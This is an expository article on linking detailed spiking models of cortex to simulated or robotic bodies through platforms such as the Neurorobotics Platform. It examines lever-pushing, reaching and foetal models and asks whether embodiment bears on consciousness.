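# Giving Detailed Cortical Simulations a Virtual or Robotic Body, and Whether It Bears on Consciousness

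## Cortical simulations that run without a body

A detailed cortical simulation is a computer model of tissue from the cerebral cortex, the layered outer sheet of the mammalian brain, with cell types, layers and connections based on anatomical and physiological data. Neuroscientists use such models to run experiments that are not possible in living tissue, such as silencing one class of cell completely or recording from every neuron at once. Most of these models have no simulated eyes, whiskers or limbs, and their outside input comes from a random number generator or a prewritten script.

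A few groups have connected models of this kind to simulated animals or robots, so that the model's activity moves the body and the body's movements change what the model senses. Their reasons are mostly scientific. Brains evolved to control bodies, so a simulated brain's activity may be unrealistic without one. Some philosophers and neuroscientists are also interested because they think conscious experience depends on having and using a body. On that view, a simulation without a body would lack something consciousness requires, however accurate its neurons were.

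### What the models contain

Cortical neurons send each other brief electrical pulses, called spikes, across contact points called synapses. A modeller has to decide how much of the process between an arriving spike and a departing one to simulate.

A point neuron has a single voltage and no branches. The most common version, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, follows one equation:

C dV/dt = g(E − V) + I

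V is the voltage across the cell's membrane, E is its resting value, and I is the current that arrives through synapses. C sets how slowly the voltage changes, and g sets how quickly it leaks back to E. When V reaches a threshold, the program records a spike, resets V and passes the spike on to the neuron's targets. *Propagation of orientation selectivity in a spiking network model* uses an even simpler synapse, in which each incoming spike immediately shifts the voltage by a fixed amount. Although its cells are simple, its wiring is elaborate and follows an earlier design by Potjans and Diesmann, who used close to 80,000 such neurons to represent the tissue under one square millimetre of cortex. Each of four layers has one excitatory population, whose spikes push other cells towards firing, and one inhibitory population, whose spikes hold them back.

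A compartmental neuron starts from the reconstructed shape of a real cell, including its dendrites, the branches that receive most of its input. The modeller divides the shape into short segments, each with its own voltage. The equation for a segment resembles the one above, but adds currents through ion channels, which are pores that open and close with the voltage, and a current from each neighbouring segment in proportion to the voltage difference between them. The position of a synapse now matters, because a signal that arrives far out on a branch fades on its way to the cell body. Isbister, Ecker and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry*, modelled part of the rat's somatosensory cortex, which processes touch, with 4.2 million neurons of this type in 60 shape classes. They fitted the channel densities until individual cells reproduced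 electrical recordings, then kept those values fixed and did not adjust individual cells or synapses to correct the behaviour of the whole network.

Neurons modelled with many compartments can still have unrealistic dendrites. The model of mouse visual cortex in *Uncovering circuit mechanisms of current sinks and sources with biophysical simulations* has a central cylinder of 51,978 compartmental neurons surrounded by 178,946 point neurons. Even the compartmental neurons have voltage-dependent channels only at the cell body, so their dendrites conduct passively. This may bear on consciousness. *Linking Brain Structure, Activity, and Cognitive Function through Computation* (Amunts, DeFelipe and colleagues, 2022) relays a proposal that the apical dendrites of pyramidal neurons (the long branches that the main excitatory cells send towards the cortical surface) work as switches, joining signals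 from the senses with signals from higher areas during conscious processing. If the proposal is right, point-neuron models leave out this switching, and models with passive dendrites probably do too, although they include the branches.

Detailed models take a lot of computing time. The model of mouse motor cortex in *Enhanced beta power emerges from simulated parkinsonian primary motor cortex* has only 10,073 neurons, but one of its cell types has more than 700 compartments, and simulating one second of activity took about two hours on a 64-node supercomputer. In November 2025, the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* announced the largest simulation of this type so far, a model of the whole mouse cortex with almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses across 86 regions. Anton Arkhipov, an investigator at the institute, told GeekWire that it ran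 32 times slower than real time on Fugaku, one of the world's fastest supercomputers. Point neurons allow much larger simulations. In September 2026, *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reported one with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. Those numbers are about the same as in a human brain, but the neurons are much simpler than real ones. They are all of the leaky integrate-and-fire type, and the strengths of the synapses never change, so the model cannot learn.

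Modellers can also build the same network at both levels. Dai, Gratiy and colleagues (2020), in *Brain Modeling ToolKit*, describe software that stores a network, such as their institute's 230,000-neuron model of mouse visual cortex, in files that either type of simulator can read. The compartmental version uses the recorded position of each synapse on the dendrites, while the point version uses only the list of which cells connect to which.

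Trained artificial networks differ from detailed cortical simulations in that they need not follow anatomy. Their units usually sum weighted inputs and pass the result through a simple function, and an algorithm adjusts the weights until the network performs some task well. A trained network can therefore steer a simulated animal convincingly without modelling cortex. Closely matching cortical tissue, in turn, does not guarantee that a model can perform any task. Knoll and Gewaltig, in *Neurorobotics*, treat function-first models and data-first reconstructions as two extremes and recommend combining them, as some recent work does. Ito, Haufler and colleagues (2026), in *Deep-learning-assisted simulation of a cortical circuit*, trained a model of mouse visual cortex with about 67,000 neurons to reproduce recorded responses to moving stripes while keeping it within biological limits, and the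 trained model then generalised to natural scenes. Because it was trained to match neural activity, it is still a model of tissue.

### What drives a simulation with no senses

A simulation of only a patch of cortex lacks the input from elsewhere that makes up much of what the patch normally receives. When Isbister and colleagues first ran their model, it produced no activity. They estimated that the full model lacked about two synapses from outside the simulated region for every one it contained. For a smaller seven-column portion, the ratio was about seven to one.

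To remedy this, they added noise by injecting into each cell body a conductance that fluctuates randomly around a set mean. When all cells had the same noise setting, some populations fired too fast while others stayed silent, or the whole network fired in bursts. So they wrote an algorithm that searched for a separate setting for each population, aiming for firing rates in the proportions recorded in living animals. There is some evidence that the noise substitutes for real input that the model lacks, since the populations that needed the most noise were also those with the most missing synapses.

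Other groups use Poisson spike trains, in which spikes arrive at random and independently of one another, at a fixed average rate. Feng and colleagues gave their neurons independent Poisson input as background. In the mouse visual cortex model with the ring of point neurons, a single Poisson source firing a thousand times a second represents the influence of the rest of the brain.

The rodent model in *Deploying and Optimizing Embodied Simulations of Large-Scale Spiking Neural Networks* (Feldotto, Eppler and colleagues, 2022) has about a million point neurons. It joins patches of motor and somatosensory cortex to the thalamus (the relay through which most sensory signals reach the cortex), the basal ganglia and the cerebellum. To give the model a resting state, the team combined Poisson generators with constant currents that hold neurons nearer to their threshold. They drew each cortical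 neuron's current from a normal distribution and optimised its mean and spread so that each population's average firing rate would match physiological data. Cortex and thalamus then fired slowly and irregularly, and two deep layers of the somatosensory patch developed a rhythm of around 40 cycles a second. The match in average rates does not test the model, because the team tuned the inputs to produce it (they concede that a few populations still fire somewhat too much). The rhythm is slightly more informative, since average rates alone do not determine it.

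The noise stands in for missing input, as the way the team joined the regions shows. The basal ganglia model first ran by itself, with random (Poisson) spike trains in place of two classes of cortical neuron. When the team attached the simulated cortex, they adjusted its output to match the rates of the random trains and gradually replaced the trains with it, so that the basal ganglia would keep working as before. Noise of this kind supplies spikes at the right rate but carries no information.

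Scripted input can carry information about events, but the model plays no part in those events. For visual cortex, the software of Dai and colleagues converts a film into spike trains using filters that imitate the visual part of the thalamus. Isbister and colleagues activated 5, 10 or 15% of the thalamic fibres entering the central column of their model, with spike times taken from recordings in living rodents. Some recordings came from anaesthetised animals whose whiskers an experimenter had deflected, and others from awake animals that were touching something with their own whiskers. In the second case, the model received the thalamic activity of an active touch, although it had no whiskers and had not moved anything. Similarly, *Multiscale model of primary motor cortex circuits* compares its model's activity with recordings from mice at rest and in movement, although the model has no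 limb.

### Open and closed loops

A small robot might have a light sensor and a wheel on each side, with each sensor setting the speed of the opposite wheel. If a lamp stands ahead and to the left, the left sensor might read 8 and the right one 4. The right wheel then turns faster, and the robot swings left until both sensors read 6 and it is driving straight at the lamp. This is a closed loop, meaning that the system's output moves a body and so changes the system's later input.

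If the robot is on a stand with its wheels off the floor, the sensors still read 8 and 4 and the right wheel still spins faster, but the readings stay at 8 and 4 for as long as the lamp burns. The sensors could also be unplugged and replaced with a list of numbers from a file. In both cases the wiring and arithmetic are unchanged, but the loop is open, which means that the output has no effect on later input. Every simulation described above runs in an open loop, including those whose input came from animals that were acting. There is plenty of feedback within the simulated tissue, since cortical neurons excite and inhibit one another constantly, but none through a body.

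A body does not by itself supply that path. Feldotto and colleagues also attached their rodent model to a simulated mouse forelimb, and activity in the motor cortex moved the limb. But the input to the simulated brain followed a set schedule, with nothing for half a second and then a strong burst of Poisson spikes. They describe no signal from the limb back to the neurons.

Feldotto and colleagues make a strong case for connecting simulated brains to a body and environment. They argue that a simulated brain must be able to interact with a realistic environment to have any relevance to data from living beings, and that only then can its activity be expected to resemble that of a real brain in natural conditions. This goes too far as a general rule. Isbister and colleagues reproduced the millisecond timing of cortical responses to whisker stimuli without a body, and recreated five published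 laboratory experiments, though they had used two of these for calibration. The argument is much more convincing for the study of motor control, where Feldotto and colleagues call the approach essential, because the brain has to deal with the results of its movements. The practice remains uncommon. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues surveyed work on five species, including mouse and human, in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025), and write that consistent integration of brain models with interactive environments is "not yet standard practice".

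### Phenomenal consciousness and four demands

Whether a simulation could be conscious is a separate question from whether it is accurate, and answering it requires a definition. A system has phenomenal consciousness if there is something it is like to be that system, meaning that it has experiences such as seeing red or feeling the pain of a burn. The term does not mean intelligence, wakefulness, or the ability to report on one's own states, though in people these often go together. None of the methods above measures phenomenal consciousness. The Allen Institute writes that its mouse cortex model may help with understanding consciousness, but it presents the model as a research tool and does not claim that the model feels anything.

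Many theories of consciousness explain it only by what happens inside the brain. The global neuronal workspace theory, which Amunts and colleagues discuss, emphasises networks that link the frontal and parietal lobes. On such a theory, a body would matter for its effect on the cortex, and well-chosen artificial input might in principle serve as well. Embodiment-based theories imply otherwise, and they set four different requirements that people often conflate under the word "embodiment".

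- **A live loop:** what the system does must be shaping what it senses, now, while the experience is going on.
- **Skilled use of the loop:** the system must have a practical grasp of how its sensory input changes as it moves, and must draw on that grasp when it perceives.
- **A body that must be kept alive:** the system must have a body that would break down if the system stopped regulating and maintaining it.
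- **A body that is physically real:** the body must consist of matter in the actual world, and a body that exists only as numbers in a physics program will not do.

A system can meet one of these demands without meeting the others. The light-seeking robot on the floor has a live loop and a physical body, but its two crossed wires are hardly a skill, and nothing it does keeps it from falling apart. Simulating the same robot in a physics program keeps the loop but removes the physical body. A simulated creature that must find simulated food or stop running has something like a life to maintain, but no physical body. A factory arm that repeats a fixed routine without sensors has a physical body but no loop. The loop and skill are the most closely related, since a system would normally need a loop to acquire a skill. But it could keep the skill after someone cut the loop, and a loop can run forever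 without the system learning anything.

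## How a simulated brain is connected to a body

A physical limb keeps moving while its controller computes. If a simulated cortex takes twenty seconds to simulate one second of activity, a robot arm it controls will drop to the table long before the command to hold it up arrives. Falotico, Vannucci and colleagues (2017), in *Connecting Artificial Brains to Robots in a Comprehensive Simulation Framework*, describe this as a dilemma. Researchers can simplify the brain model until it runs in real time and put it in a physical robot, which rules out most of the detailed models described above. Or researchers can keep the detail and simulate the body and its surroundings too, so that everything runs as slowly as the brain model requires.

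Falotico and colleagues chose to simulate the body, mainly because of speed. They add that real surroundings are hard to control and measure, whereas an experimenter can reset a simulated room exactly. How serious the dilemma is depends on the model and the hardware. Feldotto and colleagues, whose million-neuron rodent model was described above, point out that their neural simulator already runs certain networks faster than real time when run alone. The choice is practical, but it matters to anyone who thinks consciousness requires a physical body.

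### The four parts of the Neurorobotics Platform

The Human Brain Project, a research programme that the European Union funded from 2013 to 2023, built the Neurorobotics Platform to connect simulated brains to bodies. Its first release, described by Falotico and colleagues, had four main components.

NEST, a program for large networks of spiking neurons, simulated the brain. It was the only neural simulator the platform's first release supported. Falotico and colleagues class it as a point-neuron simulator, so the platform's brains could have realistic wiring but not realistic dendrites.

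Gazebo, a program roboticists use to test machines before building them, simulated the body and the room. It calculates how solid parts move under gravity, friction and contact, and what a robot's sensors would detect, such as the image from a camera on its front.

The Closed Loop Engine synchronized the two programs. It ran both in parallel for the same short slice of simulated time, during which they exchanged no data. Once both had finished, it ran the transfer functions, the pieces of code that turn body signals into neural input and neural activity into motor commands. The results became the programs' inputs for the next slice.

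Feldotto and colleagues used slices of 20 milliseconds, or fifty exchanges per simulated second. NEST works in much finer steps within each slice. In one of their test networks the step was 0.1 milliseconds, so NEST updated the neurons 200 times between exchanges.

The time a slice takes to compute does not affect the result. If the neurons need ten seconds of computer time for their 20 milliseconds, Gazebo pauses for ten seconds, then resumes with the limb's position and speed unchanged. The slices do, however, delay the simulated animal's reactions in simulated time. If a paw hits an obstacle at the very end of slice 10, the neurons receive the contact as input and respond during slice 11, and the muscles get their new command at the start of slice 12, 20 milliseconds after the contact. A contact at the start of slice 10 would take 40 milliseconds to produce a new command. Shorter slices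 would reduce the delay but require more frequent stops.

### What a transfer function does

NEST deals in spikes and currents, and Gazebo in lengths, angles, forces and pixels. Nothing in either program determines how many spikes a stretched muscle is worth, so a researcher has to decide, and writes the decision down as a short function in the programming language Python. A simple one from body to brain might be

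r = r₀ + k(L − L₀)

where L is the current length of a muscle, L₀ its resting length, r₀ the firing rate at rest, and k the number of extra spikes per second for each millimetre of stretch. If r₀ is 5, k is 20 and the muscle is one millimetre longer than at rest, r comes to 25 spikes a second. A spike generator attached to the chosen neurons then fires at that rate for the whole of the next slice. The value of k matters a good deal. With k at zero the body has no influence on the brain, and with k too high every small stretch sets off a storm of spikes.

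Going from brain to body, the function has to turn many brief spikes into one smooth command. The usual device is a leaky integrator, a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron with an infinitely high threshold. It never fires, so its voltage V simply follows the recent activity of the population it listens to. Feldotto and colleagues used V directly as the muscle command:

a = min(1, max(0, V))

Here a is the muscle's activation, from 0 (relaxed) to 1 (maximum contraction). The formula cuts off anything outside that range.

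In an animal, muscle receptors and the spinal cord do much of this conversion, and they do much more than scale a number. Kuniyoshi, Kuriyama and colleagues call their transfer function a "fictitious spinal cord" in *Embodied bidirectional simulation of a spiking cortico-basal ganglia-cerebellar-thalamic brain model* (2023). Feldotto and colleagues suggest adding a detailed spinal cord model, so that simulated tissue would determine some of what the researcher now chooses.

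Because a transfer function can be any program, it can also do most of the task. Falotico and colleagues tested the platform with a four-wheeled robot that turns anticlockwise until it sees a red screen, then drives towards it. The sensory-side function uses a standard image-processing library to calculate the percentage of red pixels in the left and right halves of the camera image. It sends those percentages as firing rates to a brain model of eight neurons. When there is no red, one of the model's two output neurons fires much faster than the other, and the motor-side function responds by spinning the wheels in opposite directions. As more red comes into view, the two rates converge, the wheels turn the same way, and the robot moves forward. The loop is closed, since each turn of the robot changes the next image. But the library does the hard part of the task, finding red in the image,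 before any neuron is involved.

In another test, the transfer function included a published model of the retina. A simulated humanoid robot, the iCub, followed a moving green circle on a red background with its eye. The retina model processed the image, and 1,280 point neurons in two layers picked out the circle's position along one horizontal stripe. The retina's output was clean when the eye was still but became noisier when it moved, because the modelled retinal cells respond to motion and the eye's movement shifted the whole scene across them. The second layer of neurons filtered out most of this noise, and the eye kept up with the target, with some overshoot when the target jumped. The robot's own movement had changed its sensory input through the retina model and the geometry of the scene, without anyone writing a rule about eye movements. The neurons' contribution was still modest,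 since a transfer function calculated the centre of the target from their spikes and steered the eye to it.

The platform also lets a researcher leave the brain out, using a "robot to robot" function that carries signals from the sensors to the motors through an ordinary control program. Falotico and colleagues used one to learn where a simulated arm's hand would end up for a given set of joint angles. The arm made random movements, the program compared its predictions with the outcome, and after 40 rounds the error was down to one centimetre. They suggest using such functions to compare a conventional controller with a neural one in the same body. This would be a useful check on any claim that a brain model produces a behaviour, because the behaviour is little evidence about the model if a few lines of ordinary code can produce the same movements.

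### One exchange in a simulated mouse

Kuniyoshi and colleagues connected a much larger brain model to a body. They used the rodent model of Feldotto and colleagues without its cerebellum, which leaves 176,465 point neurons in the primary motor cortex, the somatosensory cortex, the basal ganglia and the thalamus. The body is a mouse with one movable forelimb, which has three joints and six muscles and holds a lever. Three of the muscles push the lever and the other three pull it. The task is to alternate between pushing for one second and pulling for one second.

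The brain model ran on Fugaku, the Japanese supercomputer, and the body on an ordinary Linux computer in a laboratory. A separate model of the cerebellum ran on a cluster of graphics processors. The three machines exchanged messages over the Internet, and much of the team's effort went into the software for this. The team wrote its own transfer function to synchronise the machines, which let them exchange signals once every 100 milliseconds of simulated time.

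1. A hundred small oscillators run for 100 milliseconds. They stand in for the secondary motor cortex, which the team assumes to supply the desired movement. Each consists of neurons that inhibit one another and tire as they fire, so that one side is active until it weakens and the other takes over. At this moment the "push" side is active.
2. The oscillators' spikes go to the large neurons in layer 5B of the primary motor cortex, the type whose fibres run down towards the spinal cord in a real mouse. NEST computes 100 milliseconds for all 176,465 neurons. The program then averages the firing of the "push" and "pull" populations and scales each average. Say that it gets 0.8 for push and 0.1 for pull.
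3. The transfer function converts these rates into activations between 0 and 1. If it used them as they stand, the three pushing muscles would contract at 0.8 and the three pulling muscles at 0.1.
4. The physics program moves the limb and the lever for 100 milliseconds and reports the new lengths of the six muscles.
5. The transfer function takes the lengths of two opposing muscles of the upper arm, turns them into firing rates, and sends these to excitatory neurons in layer 4 of the somatosensory cortex, where signals from the senses normally arrive. Once all the components have finished, it gives them the next target time.

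Ten of these exchanges make up a push, and twenty a full cycle. The limb pushed and pulled with the two-second rhythm, and the layer 4 neurons alternated at the same pace as the muscles lengthened and shortened. The loop was therefore closed, since the cortex received signals from the body that its own output had produced.

It is less clear whether the body's signals then affected the movement. In the model, signals from layer 4 of the somatosensory cortex return to the motor neurons of layer 5B through the basal ganglia and the thalamus. Kuniyoshi and colleagues report that neurons in the basal ganglia and in the other layers of motor cortex fired rather uniformly, with only subtle changes over the push–pull cycle. Little information about the limb can therefore have passed along this route. The rhythm itself came from the oscillators, which received no signal from the limb. The researchers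 describe no run with the muscle signal cut, which would have settled the matter, but the mouse would probably have kept working the lever in much the same way.

The 100-millisecond exchange interval is also coarse. The oscillator neurons have a membrane time constant of 20 milliseconds, roughly how long their voltage takes to settle after a change in input, so five time constants pass between updates from the limb. This is fast enough for a lever that moves back and forth every two seconds, but too slow to catch a slip.

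The researchers fixed most of the visible behaviour in advance by setting the rhythm in the oscillators and deciding which population drives which muscles. The neurons in between were meant to pass the rhythm on. This is a reasonable design for a paper whose main purpose was to show that a supercomputer and a distant simulated body can run together, but it makes the lever movements weak evidence about what the cortical model can do.

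### Learning to push further

The limb at first moved the lever with a measured gain of 0.3. Gain is the size of the movement relative to a reference. The team set a target gain of 0.9 and let the cerebellar model raise the gain to that level.

The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, helps to correct movements, and the model follows a well-known account of how it does so. The model has about 90,000 neurons, of which 88,158 are granule cells. These excite 69 Purkinje cells, which in turn inhibit 12 output neurons. One set of fibres activates the granule cells with a copy of the motor command, and another set, the climbing fibres, carries an error signal to the Purkinje cells. When a climbing fibre fires within 50 milliseconds after a granule cell, the synapse between that granule cell and the Purkinje cell weakens. The Purkinje cells then fire less and inhibit the output neurons less, so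 these fire more, and the transfer function uses their activity to amplify the motor command.

After ten simulated seconds, the Purkinje cells had slowed from 71 to 49 spikes a second on average, and the output neurons had sped up from 71 to 84. The climbing fibres, which signal the error, had halved their rate from 6.8 to 3.4. The lever movement had grown to about 2.3 times its original size, raising the gain from 0.3 to roughly 0.7. The layer 4 neurons in the somatosensory cortex also fired more, because larger movements change the muscle lengths more. This loop does affect behaviour, since the outcome of past movements altered synapses, which changed later movements.

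Several formulas connect the cerebellar model to the rest, however, and they leave the neurons rather little to decide. The copy of the motor command tells the cerebellum only which population is ahead. The input fibres for the leading population fire at 24 spikes a second and the others at 4, however strong the command is. The climbing fibres fire at a rate of

6 × (1 − G)

where G is the actual gain on a scale from 0 to 1. The transfer function computes G, and the researchers wrote the desired gain into the program. On the output side, the amplification g depends on φ, a running average of the spikes from the 12 output neurons:

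g = 1 if φ ≤ 0.85, and g = 1 + 10(φ − 0.85) if φ > 0.85

The constant 0.85 matches the activity before learning, when twelve neurons each firing 71 times a second produced 852 spikes a second between them, or 0.85 a millisecond. This suggests that φ counts spikes per millisecond. If so, the team set the threshold at the level of activity before learning, and any rise above it is multiplied by ten. At 84 spikes a second per neuron, φ is 1.01 and g is about 2.6. An 18% rise in firing thus more than doubles the command, which is close to the enlargement the team observed. How far the lever moves therefore depends largely on the steepness of the formula, although the learning rule sets the direction of the change.

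The set-up could also make movements larger but not smaller. The rule that Kuniyoshi and colleagues describe has one term that strengthens synapses and one that weakens them, but they switched off the strengthening term to save computing time. The formula for g never gives a value below 1, so a mouse that pushed too hard could not have corrected itself.

In this arrangement, the cortex plays no part in the learning. The cerebellum's output goes straight to the transfer function, which multiplies the motor command on its way to the muscles. The change reaches the cortical model only afterwards, through its muscle input. In real animals, the cerebellum also sends signals to the cortex through the thalamus, and the earlier model of Feldotto and colleagues includes this connection.

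### A million neurons and one second of movement

That earlier model has 1,005,905 neurons and about 1.59 billion synapses. Two cerebellar regions hold more than four fifths of the neurons, and the two patches of cortex hold only 153,201. Feldotto and colleagues built the model mainly to measure how fast the platform runs. They copied the set-up of a real experiment in which a mouse, held in place, moves a joystick with its left forelimb. Their virtual limb has three moving segments and eight muscles, two for each axis of rotation.

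They themselves call the link between brain and body "naive". The transfer function reads the activity of one type of cell in the motor cortex, the elongated neurogliaform cells, and sends it to three of the eight muscles. These cells are inhibitory neurons with local connections in layer 1, at the surface of the cortex. Kuniyoshi and colleagues took their motor command from layer 5B, which matches the anatomy much better.

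As the previous section mentioned, this model's input followed a schedule. All muscles got a basic activation for the first five slices (0.1 seconds) to steady the limb, and after that the layer 1 cells controlled their three muscles. The scheduled burst of spikes went to these cells, and the limb pushed the joystick forward. The Closed Loop Engine ran the whole experiment, but the loop was open because the neurons received scheduled input instead of the joystick's position or the muscles' lengths, which the platform could have sent them.

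The joystick moved because an experimenter increased the input to one cell type and a formula converted that cell type's activity into force, so the movement shows next to nothing about the million neurons. The speed measurements do show how much computing time closed-loop work with such a model would take.

Feldotto and colleagues report a real-time factor, simulated time divided by computing time. With a single NEST process the factor was 0.0069, so one simulated second took about 145 seconds to compute. With 32 processes on 16 computers it reached 0.048, or about 21 seconds per simulated second, and with 64 it was slightly lower. In every test of the mouse model, the brain took longer to compute than the body did. A simpler network with no body, made of 225,000 randomly connected neurons and 2.5 billion synapses, kept speeding up and reached 0.15 with 64 processes.

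They give three reasons why their simulations scale worse than NEST does alone. NEST has to stop every 20 milliseconds, and each stop and restart takes time. Both simulators are idle while they exchange data. And in this version the programs sent their data as text over a web protocol, which is convenient but slow. All three delays come from the connection, and a better protocol could reduce the last one. Kuniyoshi and colleagues had a similar problem. Their model of cortex, basal ganglia and thalamus took more than ten times as long as the cerebellum or the oscillators, so everything else had to wait for it. A second computing node made it almost 60% faster, but further nodes helped only slightly.

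On the fastest setting, each simulated second took 21 seconds to compute, so an hour of practice would take the simulated mouse about 21 hours. Feldotto and colleagues simulated only one second per run, to save energy. They estimate that matching the roughly 70 million neurons of a real mouse brain would require a model 70 times larger. A simulation this slow can still be used to study a brief movement, but its speed is a serious obstacle if the animal is meant to learn a skill through its own actions.

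### The platform after the Human Brain Project

The developers rebuilt the Neurorobotics Platform shortly before its funding programme ended. According to the platform's documentation, the early design tied NEST and Gazebo tightly into the code, which made it hard to keep up with new needs and technology. Version 4.0, announced on 28 February 2023 (*NRP latest headlines*, 2023), has a central program to which researchers can attach as many simulators as they like. They can still use NEST and Gazebo, and can now also use MuJoCo, a physics simulator popular in machine learning, and OpenSim, which specialises in muscles and skeletons.

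Each simulator now has its own time step. If the physics program exchanges data every 10 milliseconds and the neural simulator every 20, the central program calls on the physics program twice as often. According to the Neurorobotics Platform's *Simulation Loop*, the central program waits at each point in simulated time for all the simulators that are due, then passes the data on. The running speed therefore still depends on the slowest simulator, and the dilemma that Falotico and colleagues described remains for anyone with a large brain model. Models that are fast enough can use a second mode that doesn't wait, which the developers recommend for loosely real-time uses. By default, this mode advances in steps of 10 milliseconds and prints a warning when it cannot keep up. Researchers still write Python functions to translate between brain and body, now called transceiver functions.

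The Human Brain Project ended later in 2023. Development of its Neurorobotics Platform seems to have slowed considerably. The platform's documentation (Neurorobotics Platform, 2023) has reached version 4.1.1 and has a 2023 copyright notice, and the newest item on its news page is still the release of 4.0. However, EBRAINS's *NRP* still describes the platform as the backbone of the closed-loop service of EBRAINS, the research infrastructure that grew out of the Human Brain Project. A successor project, EBRAINS 2.0, runs from January 2024 to December 2026. The University of Pavia's *EBRAINS 2.0* outlines a demonstration planned for the project, in which a controller that combines a spiking model of the cerebellum with artificial intelligence modules is to handle objects in a closed loop.

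## Which cortical models have been given bodies

Researchers who connect networks of spiking neurons to a body usually want to understand movement. Feldotto and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, describe many projects that aimed to build a working robot controller and others that reproduced some feature of animal movement, usually a simple one. Few of these networks represent cortex in any detail. Those that do differ in how much of the cortex they include, which signals the body sends back, and whether the cortical neurons influence the movements.

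In March 2015 the Human Brain Project announced a virtual mouse, which joined a simplified model of the mouse brain, with about 200,000 neurons, to a simulated body. When researchers touched the virtual whiskers, the corresponding part of the model's sensory cortex became active. This showed little more than that the team had wired the surface of the body to the right part of the brain, since an experimenter caused the touch and the model did not have to do anything. Rodent models later run on the project's Neurorobotics Platform could move a limb, but their cortex had at best a weak influence on its own input.

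### A small cortex that learned to reach

The cortex is far smaller but does much more in the model from *Cortical Spiking Network Interfaced with Virtual Musculoskeletal Arm and Robotic Arm* (Dura-Bernal, Zhou and colleagues, 2015). It has 512 cells, half for the somatosensory cortex and half for the motor cortex, and 192 further units that turn the state of an arm into spikes. Dura-Bernal and colleagues call this a three-layered cortex, but their layers are these three populations, not the layers of real tissue. The cells reproduce some behaviours of real neurons, such as firing in bursts or slowing down under constant input. The team used point neurons because, they explain, limited computing resources force a trade-off between the complexity of the neurons and the complexity of the network.

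The body is the arm of an average adult man, simulated with bones, tendons and muscles, and it moves at the shoulder and elbow in a horizontal plane. The muscles work in four groups, which bend or straighten one of the two joints. Every 10 milliseconds of simulated time, the arm program and the neural simulator exchange messages:

1. The arm program reports the average muscle length in each group. Each group has 48 input units, which divide the possible range of 20 centimetres between them. A unit fires 100 times a second when the length falls within its own window of 8.33 millimetres, and neighbouring windows overlap by half. Any given length therefore activates about two units per group, so that each posture has its own small set of active units.
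2. The input units excite the somatosensory cells. Because these cells receive connections from all four groups, they can respond to the posture of the whole arm and not just to one muscle.
3. The somatosensory cells excite the motor cells, which also form four groups. The program counts the spikes of each group over a short period, divides by a constant and uses the result to excite the matching muscles.

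The connections between the somatosensory and motor cells start with random strengths, and at first the arm moves aimlessly. To train the network, the team injected extra noise into one group of motor cells at a time, for up to a second and a half, which made the arm try different movements. The program checked whether each movement had brought the hand closer to a target. If it had, the program sent a reward signal to the whole network, which strengthened the synapses that had recently contributed to the activity. If the hand had moved away, those synapses grew weaker.

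After 360 simulated seconds of this training, 29 of 30 networks could reach a target on the left within a second, and 26 of 30 could reach one at the bottom. The targets were 15 centimetres from the starting position, and the hand counted as reaching one if it came within four centimetres of the centre. Each network learned to reach only one target, so it did not acquire a general ability to reach. The networks also could not stop the hand at the target, where it slowed but stayed for only 0.2 to 0.3 seconds on average.

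This loop probably matters more to the behaviour than the one in Kuniyoshi and colleagues' lever-pushing mouse, where separate oscillators set the rhythm. Apart from background noise, the muscle lengths are the only input the reaching network receives during a test. The learned connections turn the current posture into the next command, which produces the next posture. Dura-Bernal and colleagues did not try removing the feedback, but the network would probably fail to reach the target without it.

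They did test what a more realistic body contributes, by training the same network with a much simpler arm made of two line segments, whose joint angles changed in direct proportion to the spike counts. The networks learned almost equally well, with 28 and 27 successes out of 30, but the simple arm's movements were much rougher. On a measure of jerkiness that does not depend on speed or distance, the simple arm scored 28.1 and the muscled arm 0.76. Untrained networks also moved the muscled arm smoothly, with a score of 1.72. The smoothness therefore came mostly from the muscles and the weight of the limb, which average out irregular spikes, although someone watching the hand might easily have credited it to the cortex.

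These results concern the arm's movement more than the neurons. A body can make a crude controller look competent without making its activity more like that of real cortex. The model's muscle activity was clearly unrealistic in one respect, because opposing muscles contracted together more than they do in people. The team attribute this to unselective learning or to the lack of a spinal cord.

The experiment also included a physical robot arm, but it was not part of the closed loop between the cortical model and the virtual arm. The robot received the virtual arm's joint angles and copied them, with a delay of about 0.3 seconds and an average error of less than two degrees. Its motors sent their positions to the robot's own computer, but nothing went back to the neurons. If someone had held the robot by the wrist, the cortical model would still have received muscle lengths from the freely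 moving virtual arm.

### A foetus inside and outside the womb

The largest cortical network in this group of studies belongs to a simulated human foetus. *An Embodied Brain Model of the Human Foetus* (Yamada, Kanazawa and colleagues, 2016) uses 2.6 million leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and 5.3 billion synapses. Its long-range wiring comes from brain scans of 15 infants born prematurely. The team put 25 excitatory and 5 inhibitory neurons in each of the 87,555 small cubes of grey matter in the scans. About a third of a neuron's excitatory inputs follow the fibre tracts visible in the scans, and the rest come from randomly chosen neurons nearby. The model has no cortical layers or subcortical structures. It is detailed at the scale of the whole cortex but very simple at the scale of a square millimetre, where the Potjans and Diesmann design is more faithful.

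The body matches a foetus at 32 weeks of gestation. It has 21 rigid parts, 390 muscles with length and tension sensors, 3,000 touch sensors and a camera in the head. The simulated womb is an elastic sphere filled with fluid. According to a later review from the same group, *Fusing autonomy and sociality via embodied emergence and development of behaviour*, the womb is a good place to start because it is much simpler than the outside world.

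Yamada and colleagues ran the cortex alone before adding any input from the body. They gave every neuron random spikes for a tenth of a second, then left the network without input or noise. It remained active for the full minute they analysed, with slow, irregular firing that resembled recordings from living animals. Some cortical models therefore need neither a body nor continuous noise to stay active, though a body might still change the content of that activity.

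The team let the foetus move for 1,000 simulated seconds in two environments, inside the womb and on a flat, rigid bed. Everything else was the same, including the initial cortex and the learning rule. Under this rule, a synapse becomes stronger if its spike arrives shortly before the receiving neuron fires, and weaker if it arrives shortly after. The weakening steps are slightly larger (0.0012 against 0.001), so connections between neurons that fire independently of each other gradually fade, while connections between neurons that repeatedly fire in sequence survive.

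In the womb, fluid and membrane press on neighbouring patches of skin at once, so touch signals within a body part were more strongly correlated than on the bed. On the bed, a leg pushing against the surface changes the forces on the rest of the body, so signals from the muscles of different body parts were more strongly correlated than in the womb.

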